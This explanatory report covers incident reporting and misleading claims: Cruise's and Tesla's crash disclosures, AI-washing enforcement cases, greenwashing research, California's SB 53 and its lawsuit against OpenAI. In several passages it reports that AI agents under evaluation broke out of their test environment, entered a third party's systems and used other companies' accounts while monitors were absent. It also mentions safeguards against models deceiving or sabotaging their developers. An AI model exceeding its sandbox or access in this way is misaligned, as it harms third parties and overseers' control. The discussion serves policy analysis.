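On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging, as did its second report about ten days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after learning of the dragging from another agency.

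The penalties came later and were small. In June 2024 California's utilities regulator approved a $112,500 penalty, and that September NHTSA imposed one of $1.5 million. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

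Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. At those meetings staff relied on the full video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interfered and nobody described it aloud. The firm blamed bad judgment and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive officials. Staff had been preoccupied with correcting the impression that their car had caused the accident.

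Cruise still later admitted to the false report. Both findings can be right, since people eager to defend their company may not notice that they are leaving out facts.

### Tesla's late and redacted reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reports. Manufacturers had to report most of these crashes within one to five days, but Tesla submitted many reports several months after the crashes, some of them in a single batch. Tesla told NHTSA that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. The maximum penalty is about $27,900 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. As of early 2026, NHTSA had not announced any findings or a fine.

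A data fault is a plausible explanation, and a company trying to hide crashes would be unlikely to have reported them in bulk. Late reporting still misled anyone who looked at the figures in the meantime, because they showed too few crashes.

Tesla also keeps the descriptions of its crashes from the public. NHTSA's form lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Tesla routinely claimed it for the narratives, while operators of driverless cars such as Waymo let the public read theirs. When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the withheld data, Tesla argued that rivals could use it to compare versions of its software.

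In February 2026, the news site Electrek reported that Tesla was still withholding its crash narratives and was the only operator of automated cars doing so. It also found that Tesla had revised its report of a July 2025 robotaxi crash five months later, from property damage only to an injury that required hospital treatment. Without the narrative, readers can't tell whether Tesla learned something new or had initially understated the crash's severity.

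NHTSA receives the full text of Tesla's reports and can investigate what the public can't see. California alleges that OpenAI gave redacted documents to the investigators themselves, which would be more serious if true. A company may have valid reasons to protect third parties or legal advice even from a regulator, but the regulator then has to go to court to test those reasons.

### How a true report leaves things out

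The state AI laws require so little that a developer can leave out most of what matters and still comply. If OpenAI had decided that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, it could have met the content requirements with the dates, a sentence on why the event qualified, a sentence saying that models under test had entered a third party's systems, and a note about internal use. The report could have omitted the alert of 27 June, the missing monitors, and the agents' use of accounts on other companies' services. Arnold and Llerena would also want reports to say how the developer detected the event and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

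Late filing is the easiest omission to spot if someone knows when the incident happened. A company can also file an almost empty report on time and leave the details for an amendment, which is optional under the state laws.

Vague explanations of a cause are harder to catch because several causes can be true at once. OpenAI's technical report attributes the breach to previously unknown flaws in another company's software and to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The Attorney General calls the same attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's report contains support for both views, since it also says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If a company gave only the first explanation, its report would be accurate, but a regulator would conclude that the software maker should fix its product.

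A company can also hide information by summarising, which, unlike redaction, doesn't show readers that something is missing. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of the models' own reasoning, unlike METR's report. The criticism of the report is fair, though OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes many of the agents' thoughts and messages.

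Splitting one event into several incidents can bring each below a reporting threshold. The $1 billion threshold for property damage, for example, applies to a single incident. If a model carries out three linked attacks that each cause $400 million in damage, the total is $1.2 billion, but a developer that treats them as separate incidents can conclude that none qualifies.

A developer could also merge several incidents into one. For example, it could describe 80 escapes as one continuing problem with its test environment, which would reduce the number of reports and possible violations. Merging can also happen without any intent to mislead. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025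 cases, because some of them summarised many conversations.

### Telling omission from uncertainty in the first days

A company that has just discovered an incident knows little about it, so a regulator that punishes every gap in early reports will get later and vaguer ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send only a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with containing the incident, and provide the details once it is over. But it is hard to decide afterwards whether a gap in the first notice was honest.

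The most useful evidence that a company omitted something deliberately is what its employees knew when it filed. In the Cruise case, messages and interviews showed that many people knew about the dragging, so uncertainty can't explain why the company left it out. It is weaker evidence that the missing facts would all have embarrassed the company. Investigators usually find that a breach went further than they first thought, so honest early reports also tend to be too mild. Six missing facts would therefore all be embarrassing more often than the 1 time in 64 expected if each gap were equally likely to go either way.

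It also matters whether the company said what it didn't yet know. With its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI gave notice that a review was under way and that a technical report would follow, and it added a dated update on 29 July. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't show a failure of reporting, because a dated correction preserves the record of what the company knew and when, while a silent edit destroys it.

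A correction can come too late even if it is dated. Outsiders learned from the August technical report that on-call staff had looked into the agents' behaviour in June and let the evaluation continue. Some employees already knew this, but the people who wrote the July statement may not have. Only internal records, such as the log of the June alert and drafts of the statement, could show whether anyone had connected the alert to the statement by 21 July.

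## Overstated claims about AI use and the cases against them

Cruise and Tesla reported bad news to regulators late or incompletely, but companies describing their AI to investors and customers are tempted to exaggerate. AI washing means overstating a company's use of AI or the abilities of its AI products. American agencies have brought well over a dozen AI washing cases since 2024, all under older laws on fraud and deceptive advertising. The new AI reporting laws do not yet have a comparable enforcement record.

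### What was false

The cases differ in what the company misrepresented. Some companies had no AI of the kind they advertised, some used people to do work they credited to AI, and some had real software but made untested or invented claims about its performance. In others, the false claims were about money or customers, and the company used AI only as a sales pitch.

| Company | What was false | Claim | Truth, according to the agency | Legal basis | Outcome |
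|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | The AI | Its AI learned from client data to pick winning companies | It lacked the AI it described | Advisers Act, Marketing Rule | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | The AI | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It didn't use AI as claimed | Advisers Act, Marketing Rule | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Who did the work | Its voice system eliminated human order-taking | Workers abroad entered most orders | Securities Act and Exchange Act | Order to stop, no penalty |
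| Nate's founder, 2025 | Who did the work | The app bought goods online without human help | Automation was "effectively zero" | Criminal securities and wire fraud, plus a civil suit | Not-guilty plea |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Performance | Its chatbot could do a lawyer's work | It never tested this | FTC Act | $193,000 payment |
| Workado, 2025 | Performance | Its detector spotted AI text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy was 53% on general text | FTC Act | Order to stop, no penalty |
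| GenesisAI, 2026 | Money and customers | Revenue would reach $250 million, and customers were waiting | The forecasts had no basis and the waitlist didn't exist | Securities Act | $50,000 penalty and $50,000 repayment, plus interest |

The SEC (2024) cited two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, as examples of AI washing. The Marketing Rule prohibits registered advisers from advertising any untrue statement of material fact, and investigators can check whether a firm uses AI. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

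Outright frauds also make false claims about AI. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports an SEC lawsuit over a crypto platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors with AI trading signals that never existed. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) puts the losses from such schemes at more than $15 million, a total that may include the same victims. These cases reveal little about corporate reporting, because the schemes had no real business to report on.

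### People behind the software

Presto sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company told investors in five registration statements that the system eliminated human order-taking. In the version Presto built itself, software transcribed the customer's speech, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. Until September 2022, Presto used a supplier's software rather than its own.

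Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff and not those by its own off-site workers. In December 2023, after the SEC had begun investigating, Presto disclosed that the rate averaged 85% at restaurants using its own technology, and that off-site workers handled 100% of orders at most of those restaurants. A reader who saw the 85% without the definition would have thought that the software took 85% of orders by itself.

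Presto's executives knew about the problem. In October 2022, one warned colleagues that "automation rate" implied nobody was supervising the orders. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was quoting accuracy to investors without disclosing that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". But the SEC used a section of the Securities Act that requires only negligence, so it did not have to prove anyone meant to deceive. The state AI laws' ban on false statements may work similarly, so an honest but careless claim about catastrophic risk could break the law.

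Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, allegedly told investors that the app completed purchases without human intervention, apart from a few "edge cases". According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a "trade secret". Developers can also cite trade secrets when they redact a safety document under the state AI laws.

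The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) describes a parallel civil suit over the $42 million that Nate raised. The SEC wants Saniger to repay gains, pay penalties and be barred from running listed companies. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty and that the criminal court set a conference for 5 November 2026. Most defendants in the SEC's earlier AI cases settled, so a trial would be the first real test of how far its theory of AI washing reaches.

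### Untested performance and invented customers

DoNotPay did have a chatbot, which it advertised as a "robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, objected that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. Advertisers must have evidence for an objective claim before they make it, so the FTC didn't need to show that the chatbot performed poorly. Workado advertised an accuracy figure for its detector, but the FTC alleged that independent testing on general text found it little better than a coin toss.

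According to SEC allegations summarised by Quinn Emanuel, the advertising company Kubient said in its offering documents that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products, although it had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, but prosecutors presented the case as accounting fraud, so the sentence isn't a measure of the penalty for a false claim about AI.

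The biggest prosecution of 2026 also concerned accounting. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the April indictment of two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software and traded under the symbol AILE. Prosecutors allege that the company invented at least 90% of the roughly $421 million in revenue it reported for 2023, using sham customers and round-trip transfers of investors' money. In August the SEC again alleged only negligence when it settled with a start-up that had raised $5.3 million from more than 4,000 small investors for a marketplace that was never commercially viable (*GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026).

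### Small penalties for small firms

GenesisAI's founder will pay about $109,000 including interest, or 2% of what the company raised. Presto raised roughly $59 million in two share sales while making its false statements and paid no penalty. The start-up Air AI sold products to entrepreneurs and small businesses with false promises about earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that customers lost about $19 million, and that the operators will pay the FTC $50,000, about a quarter of one percent of those losses, because they can't afford the full amount.

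Other defendants were smaller still. BCLP's *Artificial intelligence stays in the SEC's cross hairs* describes penalties of $250,000 and $60,000 for two people connected with Rimar, an investment firm, and a case against Destiny Robotics, which had raised $141,000. None of these companies trains frontier models. The SEC (2026) obtained $343 million in civil penalties in the fiscal year ending September 2026, an average of about $1.5 million for each of its 235 standalone actions.

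Penalties were small partly because the agencies acted late. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months before the SEC's order, and the SEC took the company's finances into account. Nate collapsed in 2023, two years before the charges. iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy 16 months before the indictment. A company that exaggerates, raises money and then builds what it promised is much less likely to appear among these cases, so AI washing probably ends in business failure less often than they suggest.

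Private lawsuits and charges against individuals pose a larger threat. The SEC charged at least one person in two thirds of its standalone actions that fiscal year. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to figures that Quinn Emanuel cites. The FTC brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, many over claims made to other businesses (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*). It also charged some suppliers that wrote deceptive marketing material for others to use.

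Bigger companies may face cases next. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in an interview published on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that inaccurate statements about business risks could lead to action, and that Woodcock's main concern was accurate disclosure of "material information". Reuters did not name any company under examination. The fraud laws also cover private share sales such as Nate's, so they could reach an AI developer without listed shares. But information about a dangerous model might not count as material if the model poses no threat to its developer's profits.

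### Comparing talk with staff

Enforcement cases include only companies that someone caught. To look for AI washing more widely, researchers compare companies' claims about AI with evidence of how they use it. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) studied 721 listed American companies from 2016 to mid-2024, using transcripts of their quarterly earnings calls and their employees' résumés. Li left out technology companies, so the study doesn't cover AI developers.

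To measure talk, Li identified the 100 terms each year whose use by managers was most similar to that of "AI". Li then used ChatGPT to select the passages containing these terms that described current, in-house AI investment requiring skilled staff. The talk score is the number of these terms in the selected passages, weighted by closeness to "AI", per 100 words of the managers' prepared remarks. The staff score is the percentage of jobs whose descriptions contain an AI term. For example, a weighted count of 9 in a 3,000-word presentation gives a talk score of 0.3, and 12 AI jobs out of 2,000 give a staff score of 0.6.

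Li found that companies that talked more about AI than others also hired more AI staff, but large, rich companies do more of both. When a company talked about AI more than usual, its AI staff didn't grow faster over the next two years. Talk predicted hiring before 2019, but the link weakened after that. Companies with more AI staff later had more AI patents, but talking more about AI wasn't linked to later patents.

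In a conference poster on the same study, Li reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in talk about AI went with a 0.2% gain in share price in the three days around the call, or $20 million for a company worth $10 billion. (The 2025 draft gives 0.25 "basis point", or 0.0025%, which looks like a slip.) Within a year the gain had turned into a loss of 1.9%. A similar rise in AI staff had no immediate effect but went with a 9.3% gain over 12 months.

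The reversal is less certain than the early gain. In the draft, talk was still associated with higher returns up to a year later, and the penalty fell on companies that talked but had no AI staff in the following four quarters. The two versions also define talk differently, as current investment in the draft and as future plans in the poster.

Li's evidence on motive is more persuasive. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk by almost a full standard deviation more than those whose chief executives had the least to gain. Their AI staff barely changed by comparison. Companies also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of an upcoming share sale, and the market rewarded that talk about seven times as much as usual. This pattern follows from Verrecchia's point that managers care most about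 the current share price when they are about to issue shares. The extra talk could also be innocent, since a company may be selling shares because it plans to spend the money on AI.

### Do competitors make companies exaggerate or hide?

The theory of costly disclosure suggests that rivalry should make companies disclose less. Understating AI investment is called "AI hushing", and overstating it is "AI washing". Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, tested which of the two rivalry encourages more. Ju ranked each company among its peers from one to ten on how much it said about past AI investment and on the share of its employees with AI skills, then subtracted the second rank from the first. A company ranked 8 for disclosure and 3 for staff scores +5, which suggests washing, and the reverse scores −5, which suggests hushing.

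Ju found that pressure from rivals' research spending pushed companies towards AI washing. An increase of one standard deviation in this pressure raised a company's AI-washing score by 0.78, about 15% of the score's standard deviation. Companies both talked more about AI and invested more in it, but talk rose more. To check that the pressure was the cause, Ju used tax credits that encouraged rivals in other states to do more research, and found an effect in the same direction. The effect was stronger among leaders and laggards in AI investment. Securities lawsuits over AI washing were concentrated among companies with high scores.

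Because the scores compare ranks, they can't show how common exaggeration is. If every company in an industry doubled its claims, no rank or score would change. For the same reason, some companies will look like hushers whenever others look like washers, even if all are honest. Ju finds that pressured companies overstate more than their peers, but this doesn't show that hushing is rare. Ju also notes that the SEC pays hushing little attention.

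Research on China has reached similar conclusions to Li's. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured AI talk by multiplying the frequency of AI terms in company reports by an AI model's score for how exaggerated the companies' investor slides were. They measured real investment by combining patents, spending on AI assets and the pay of technical staff. Talk did not predict later investment, and the gap between the two was wider at companies short of finance. Shares in companies that scored high on talk did unusually well for three to six months after disclosure and badly over the following six. Long-term investors such as social security funds sold early, partly because they visited the companies in person. However, a low exaggeration score may reflect dull slide design as much as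 honesty.

The newest study, *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026), examines only the wording of disclosures. It covers 26,279 AI passages in SEC filings by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, AI passages rose from 29 to 185 per 100 filings, a 6.3-fold increase. Passages describing AI in actual use rose 3.3-fold, so their share fell from 26% to 13%. A language model first sorted the passages but missed almost half of those about actual use, so Karasan corrected the totals with a reviewed sample of 1,000.

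Most of the growth came from general or unclear passages, and the share about plans did not rise. Some of those general passages are warnings about AI's risks, so they are not boasts. Karasan says the figures can't establish a motive, and companies did report much more real use than before.

### Plans, contractors and faulty measures

A gap between how much a company talks about AI and how many AI staff it employs is weak evidence of deceit, partly because the company may be describing plans. Li keeps only passages that ChatGPT classified as current, but also says in the draft that most AI talk is about investment planned for the next year or two. If management later drops such a plan, the gap looks the same as if the company had lied.

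Companies that use contractors may also describe their AI use truthfully without hiring AI staff. Li removed passages that mention outsourcing, but a company that buys an AI tool and says only "our AI handles claims" stays in the sample and shows no AI hiring. Since 2022, many companies have been able to use capable AI through a subscription without employing specialists, which could explain part of the weaker link between AI claims and AI hiring after 2019. Buying AI from a supplier isn't a complete defence, though, since the SEC punished Presto partly for claiming that a supplier's software was its own.

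Faulty measurement explains some of the rest. Résumés are incomplete, and Li notes that more job descriptions may be missing in later years, when the gap appeared. Random errors in either score also make a real link look weaker.

Even a good measure would flag many honest companies. Suppose that 5% of companies deceive investors about AI and all of them show a gap, while 20% of honest companies show one because of plans, contractors or bad data. The share of flagged companies that deceive is then

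0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.21,

so about four in five of them would be honest. A regulator could use such a score to decide whom to question first, but not whom to punish.

Other research finds more substance in companies' disclosures. *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a study of annual reports from 2010 to 2023. Companies with more AI-skilled employees were more likely to mention AI, and those that mentioned it later grew faster in sales, staff and investment. This fits Li's comparison between companies. Annual reports also carry more legal risk than a chief executive's remarks on a call, which may matter too.

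### From AI use to safety

Investors can eventually check most claims about AI use. Auditors can trace revenue through bank accounts, and payroll records show who entered the orders. Claims about rare catastrophes are harder to check. Suppose a developer says its model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the real chance is 5%. Five years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.3 times as likely if the claim were true (99.5%) as they are at the real rate (77%).

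Statements about safety practices are easier to check, and the AI-washing cases apply to them more directly. California's allegation that OpenAI didn't carry out the monitoring it had promised resembles the case against Presto, because both concern whether the company did what it described. A developer could also report a figure like Presto's "non-intervention" rate. For example, it could accurately report that it monitors 95% of its agents' sessions when the other 5% are the long, risky ones.

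The FTC's requirement that companies have evidence before they make a claim could help with some claims that nobody can disprove. An agency can ask which tests support a statement that a model can't help build a weapon, just as the FTC asked DoNotPay for tests of its chatbot. But a company may have no test that could establish the chance of a catastrophe.

The chance to profit also helps expose false claims about AI. In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, which made money by betting against companies it criticised, accused iLearningEngines of inventing customers, and the shares lost more than half their value. Few people stand to profit from revealing an incident inside an AI lab. Investigators in the Presto case also had access to the company's internal messages. The reporting section of California's AI law doesn't give such access to the office that receives incident reports.

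These agencies mainly punished companies for claiming too much. Investors rarely complain when a product turns out to be more capable than the company admitted, unless they sold their shares too early. Safety regulators have the most to fear from understated capabilities, but no AI-washing case so far has dealt with them.

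## Safety commitments compared with environmental claims

Companies made promises about pollution long before AI developers published safety frameworks, and researchers have checked many of those promises against measured emissions. Greenwashing means presenting environmental performance as better than it is, and it rarely requires an outright lie. A company can publish favourable facts and omit unfavourable ones, which researchers call selective disclosure, or adopt a policy that exists only on paper, which they call symbolic compliance. AI developers can do both when they describe their safety work.

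### True reductions and rising emissions

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy opened a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. A company could report on its whole business or on single projects, and it had considerable freedom in choosing the baseline. For example, a utility's emissions might rise from 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide one year to 53 million the next because it sold more electricity. If it also refitted one plant and saved a million tonnes there, it could truthfully report a reduction of a million tonnes.

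*Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared what electric utilities reported to the US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and utilities that stayed out cut their emissions over the same period. Joining had no significant effect on a utility's carbon emissions per unit of electricity. Relying on the registry to identify cleaner utilities would therefore have been misleading.

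The registry probably didn't make anyone pollute more. Utilities with growing emissions may have had more to gain from reporting good news. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, a 2015 follow-up by Kim and Lyon, found that some utilities understated their reductions, perhaps because shareholders might have seen the spending on them as waste.

### Measuring what companies leave out

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 listed companies based in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. For each company, they calculated the percentage of relevant environmental measures, such as water use or waste, that it disclosed, and then the same percentage with each measure weighted by the damage it represented. If a company discloses eight of ten measures, the first figure is 80%. If the two it withholds account for 70% of its damage, the second is 30%, and the gap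 of 50 percentage points measures how selective its disclosure is.

Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries that exposed them to scrutiny and global norms. This is probably because heavy polluters expect people to look closely. But a company that discloses nothing also scores zero for selectivity, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company is open.

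The same method could work for AI safety tests. A developer that publishes 18 of 20 results looks much less open if the two missing tests measured whether a model could help with biological weapons or escape human control. Environmental researchers can weight each pollutant by its estimated damage, but there are no agreed weights for AI risks, and outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran.

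### When the threat of exposure produces silence

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) explains why more scrutiny can backfire, even if scrutiny makes companies less selective about what they disclose. In its model, a company has two activities, each of which turned out well or badly for the environment, and the public can't be sure that the company knows the results. An activist group may audit the company and punish it for publicising a success while hiding a failure.

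The table below uses invented figures for a company with one success, worth 1, and one failure, worth 0. Each entry is what the public thinks the whole record is worth, minus any penalty the company expects.

| What the company publishes | Company with a good reputation | Company with a poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the success, with no penalty | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Only the success, with an expected penalty of 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
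| Nothing | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Without a penalty for greenwashing, each company publishes only its successful result. With the penalty, the company with a poor reputation publishes both results, because the public would assume the worst if it said nothing. The company with a good reputation publishes neither, because people already think well of it.

Companies sometimes hide good environmental work, which is known as greenhushing. Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2017) audited 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that they told customers about only 30% of their sustainability practices. In a 2022 survey of about 1,200 large companies by South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, roughly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. In South Pole's next survey, published in early 2024, 58% of companies said they were cutting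 back on climate communication.

These surveys are weak evidence that companies are unduly modest, because they rely on self-reporting and South Pole has a commercial interest in the subject. A company that stops advertising a target it was going to miss would also count as a greenhusher, even though dropping the claim would leave the public better informed.

### Policies on paper

Symbolic compliance is harder to detect than selective disclosure, because the policy looks sound. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Member companies did not improve their environmental performance faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. At the time the programme had no outside checks and no real penalty for members that ignored it.

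The best-known enforcement case concerns DWS, an asset manager that Deutsche Bank controls. DWS advertised itself as a leader in ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance factors into account, and had a written policy on how staff should do this. In September 2023 the SEC found that DWS had failed to carry out parts of the policy adequately between 2018 and late 2021, and DWS paid $19 million. In April 2025 prosecutors in Frankfurt fined it €25 million, about 1% of its annual revenue, for advertising that didn't match its practice.

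Investors had already punished DWS far more severely. After news of the American investigation in August 2021, its shares fell by more than 13% in one day, cutting its market value by roughly €1 billion. DWS also reduced its claims. It had described €459 billion of its assets as "ESG integrated" in its report for 2020, but a year later, under a stricter definition, it counted only €115 billion as ESG assets. The new figure was 75% lower and almost certainly more accurate.

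### What mandatory reporting changed

*Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021) reviews the research on compulsory sustainability reports. It concludes that mandates can give investors better information and can change what companies do, since customers, employees and activists also read the reports. But a mandate is unlikely to achieve much without clear standards and enforcement, because companies with a lot of discretion can fill a report with boilerplate. The review draws heavily on research into financial reporting because direct evidence on sustainability mandates was still thin.

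Some of the clearest results come from rules that required companies to publish a number.

| Rule | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US-listed mine owners must put safety records in their financial reports | Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) | Safety citations fell about 11% and injuries about 13%; labour productivity fell slightly |
| Listed British companies must report carbon emissions | Downar and colleagues (2021) | Emissions fell about 8% relative to comparable companies |
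| Large American emitters must report greenhouse gases for each site | Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) | Power plants' emission rates fell 7% |

The mining result is the most surprising because the safety records were already public on a government website. Showing them to investors seems to have been enough to change how companies ran their mines, with a small loss of output. The power-plant result is less encouraging than it looks because Yang, Muller and Liang found signs that companies with both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some emissions to the plants that didn't report.

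In all three cases, someone outside the company could check the number. Federal inspectors issue the mine citations, and anyone who knows how much fuel a power plant burned can estimate its emissions. A safety framework consists mostly of descriptions, so its readers cannot make a similar calculation.

### California's ban on false safety statements

Until 2026, an American developer could break the promises in its own safety framework without violating any AI law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their frameworks,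 either.

The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so it could apply to selective disclosure. However, it does not cover statements about ordinary harms, such as how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, unless the framework deals with those harms.

The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers only a developer's statements. A developer that reasonably but wrongly believed it was following its framework would have a defence for saying so, but would still have breached the separate duty to comply with the framework.

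Legislators added the exception to answer opponents of the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Dropping the audits matters more for symbolic compliance than cutting the penalty, since an auditor could have compared the framework with what staff were doing. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* says the law provides only "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. That understates the duty to comply, which is binding, but it fairly describes what outsiders can see.

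### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out risk levels and the safeguards each one requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was treating it as "High" as a precaution.

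OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for High-risk cyber models, to prevent a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no sign of these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report on the model.

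Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release, and that the company couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitute measures and its staff's judgment. California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

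OpenAI may have been right about the rule's intended meaning, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether the model met the condition. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. OpenAI's explanation would also have been more convincing if it had been published months before the model rather than with it.

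However, OpenAI exposed itself to the accusation by rating the model High without being sure. If it had waited for proof, it would not have had to explain its safeguards. If a regulator treats every cautious rating as the start of a violation, companies will probably give fewer cautious ratings.

### California's lawsuit

California's case over the Hugging Face breach rests on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 does not appear in the caption of the Attorney General's complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls.

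Much of the complaint's introduction concerns OpenAI's assurances about safety. According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (closed computing environments) strong enough to prevent damage outside them. It also allegedly assured the public that it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls these statements misleading, alleging that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak to contain the models.

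The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. Boone reports that the state argues the company's conduct endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

California's older unfair competition law has some advantages for the state over SB 53. Prosecutors need only show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and good faith is generally no defence. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. Penalties for misleading 10,000 customers could then reach $25 million. The state also does not have to connect the statements to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

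OpenAI can also argue that its statements were vague praise, which courts tend to treat as something no reasonable person relies on. Calling monitoring "robust" comes close to that. A promise of constant oversight would be a factual claim that activity logs could disprove, so a lot depends on OpenAI's exact words. Its monitors covered most internal coding work but none of the evaluations behind the breach. A general statement that it monitored its models could therefore have been accurate about most of its activity but misleading about those evaluations, much like a utility's report on its one refitted plant.

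OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded publicly mostly by describing what the company has done since July. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. These steps may help the company argue that no court order is necessary, but they don't address the allegation that its earlier assurances were untrue.

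The case is at its first stage. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### Do penalties teach companies to promise less?

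If the law punishes developers for departing from their safety frameworks, they may promise less in them. European fund managers responded similarly when they gave up a demanding label after the regulator tightened its definition. Developers might also say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where no law requires them to say anything.

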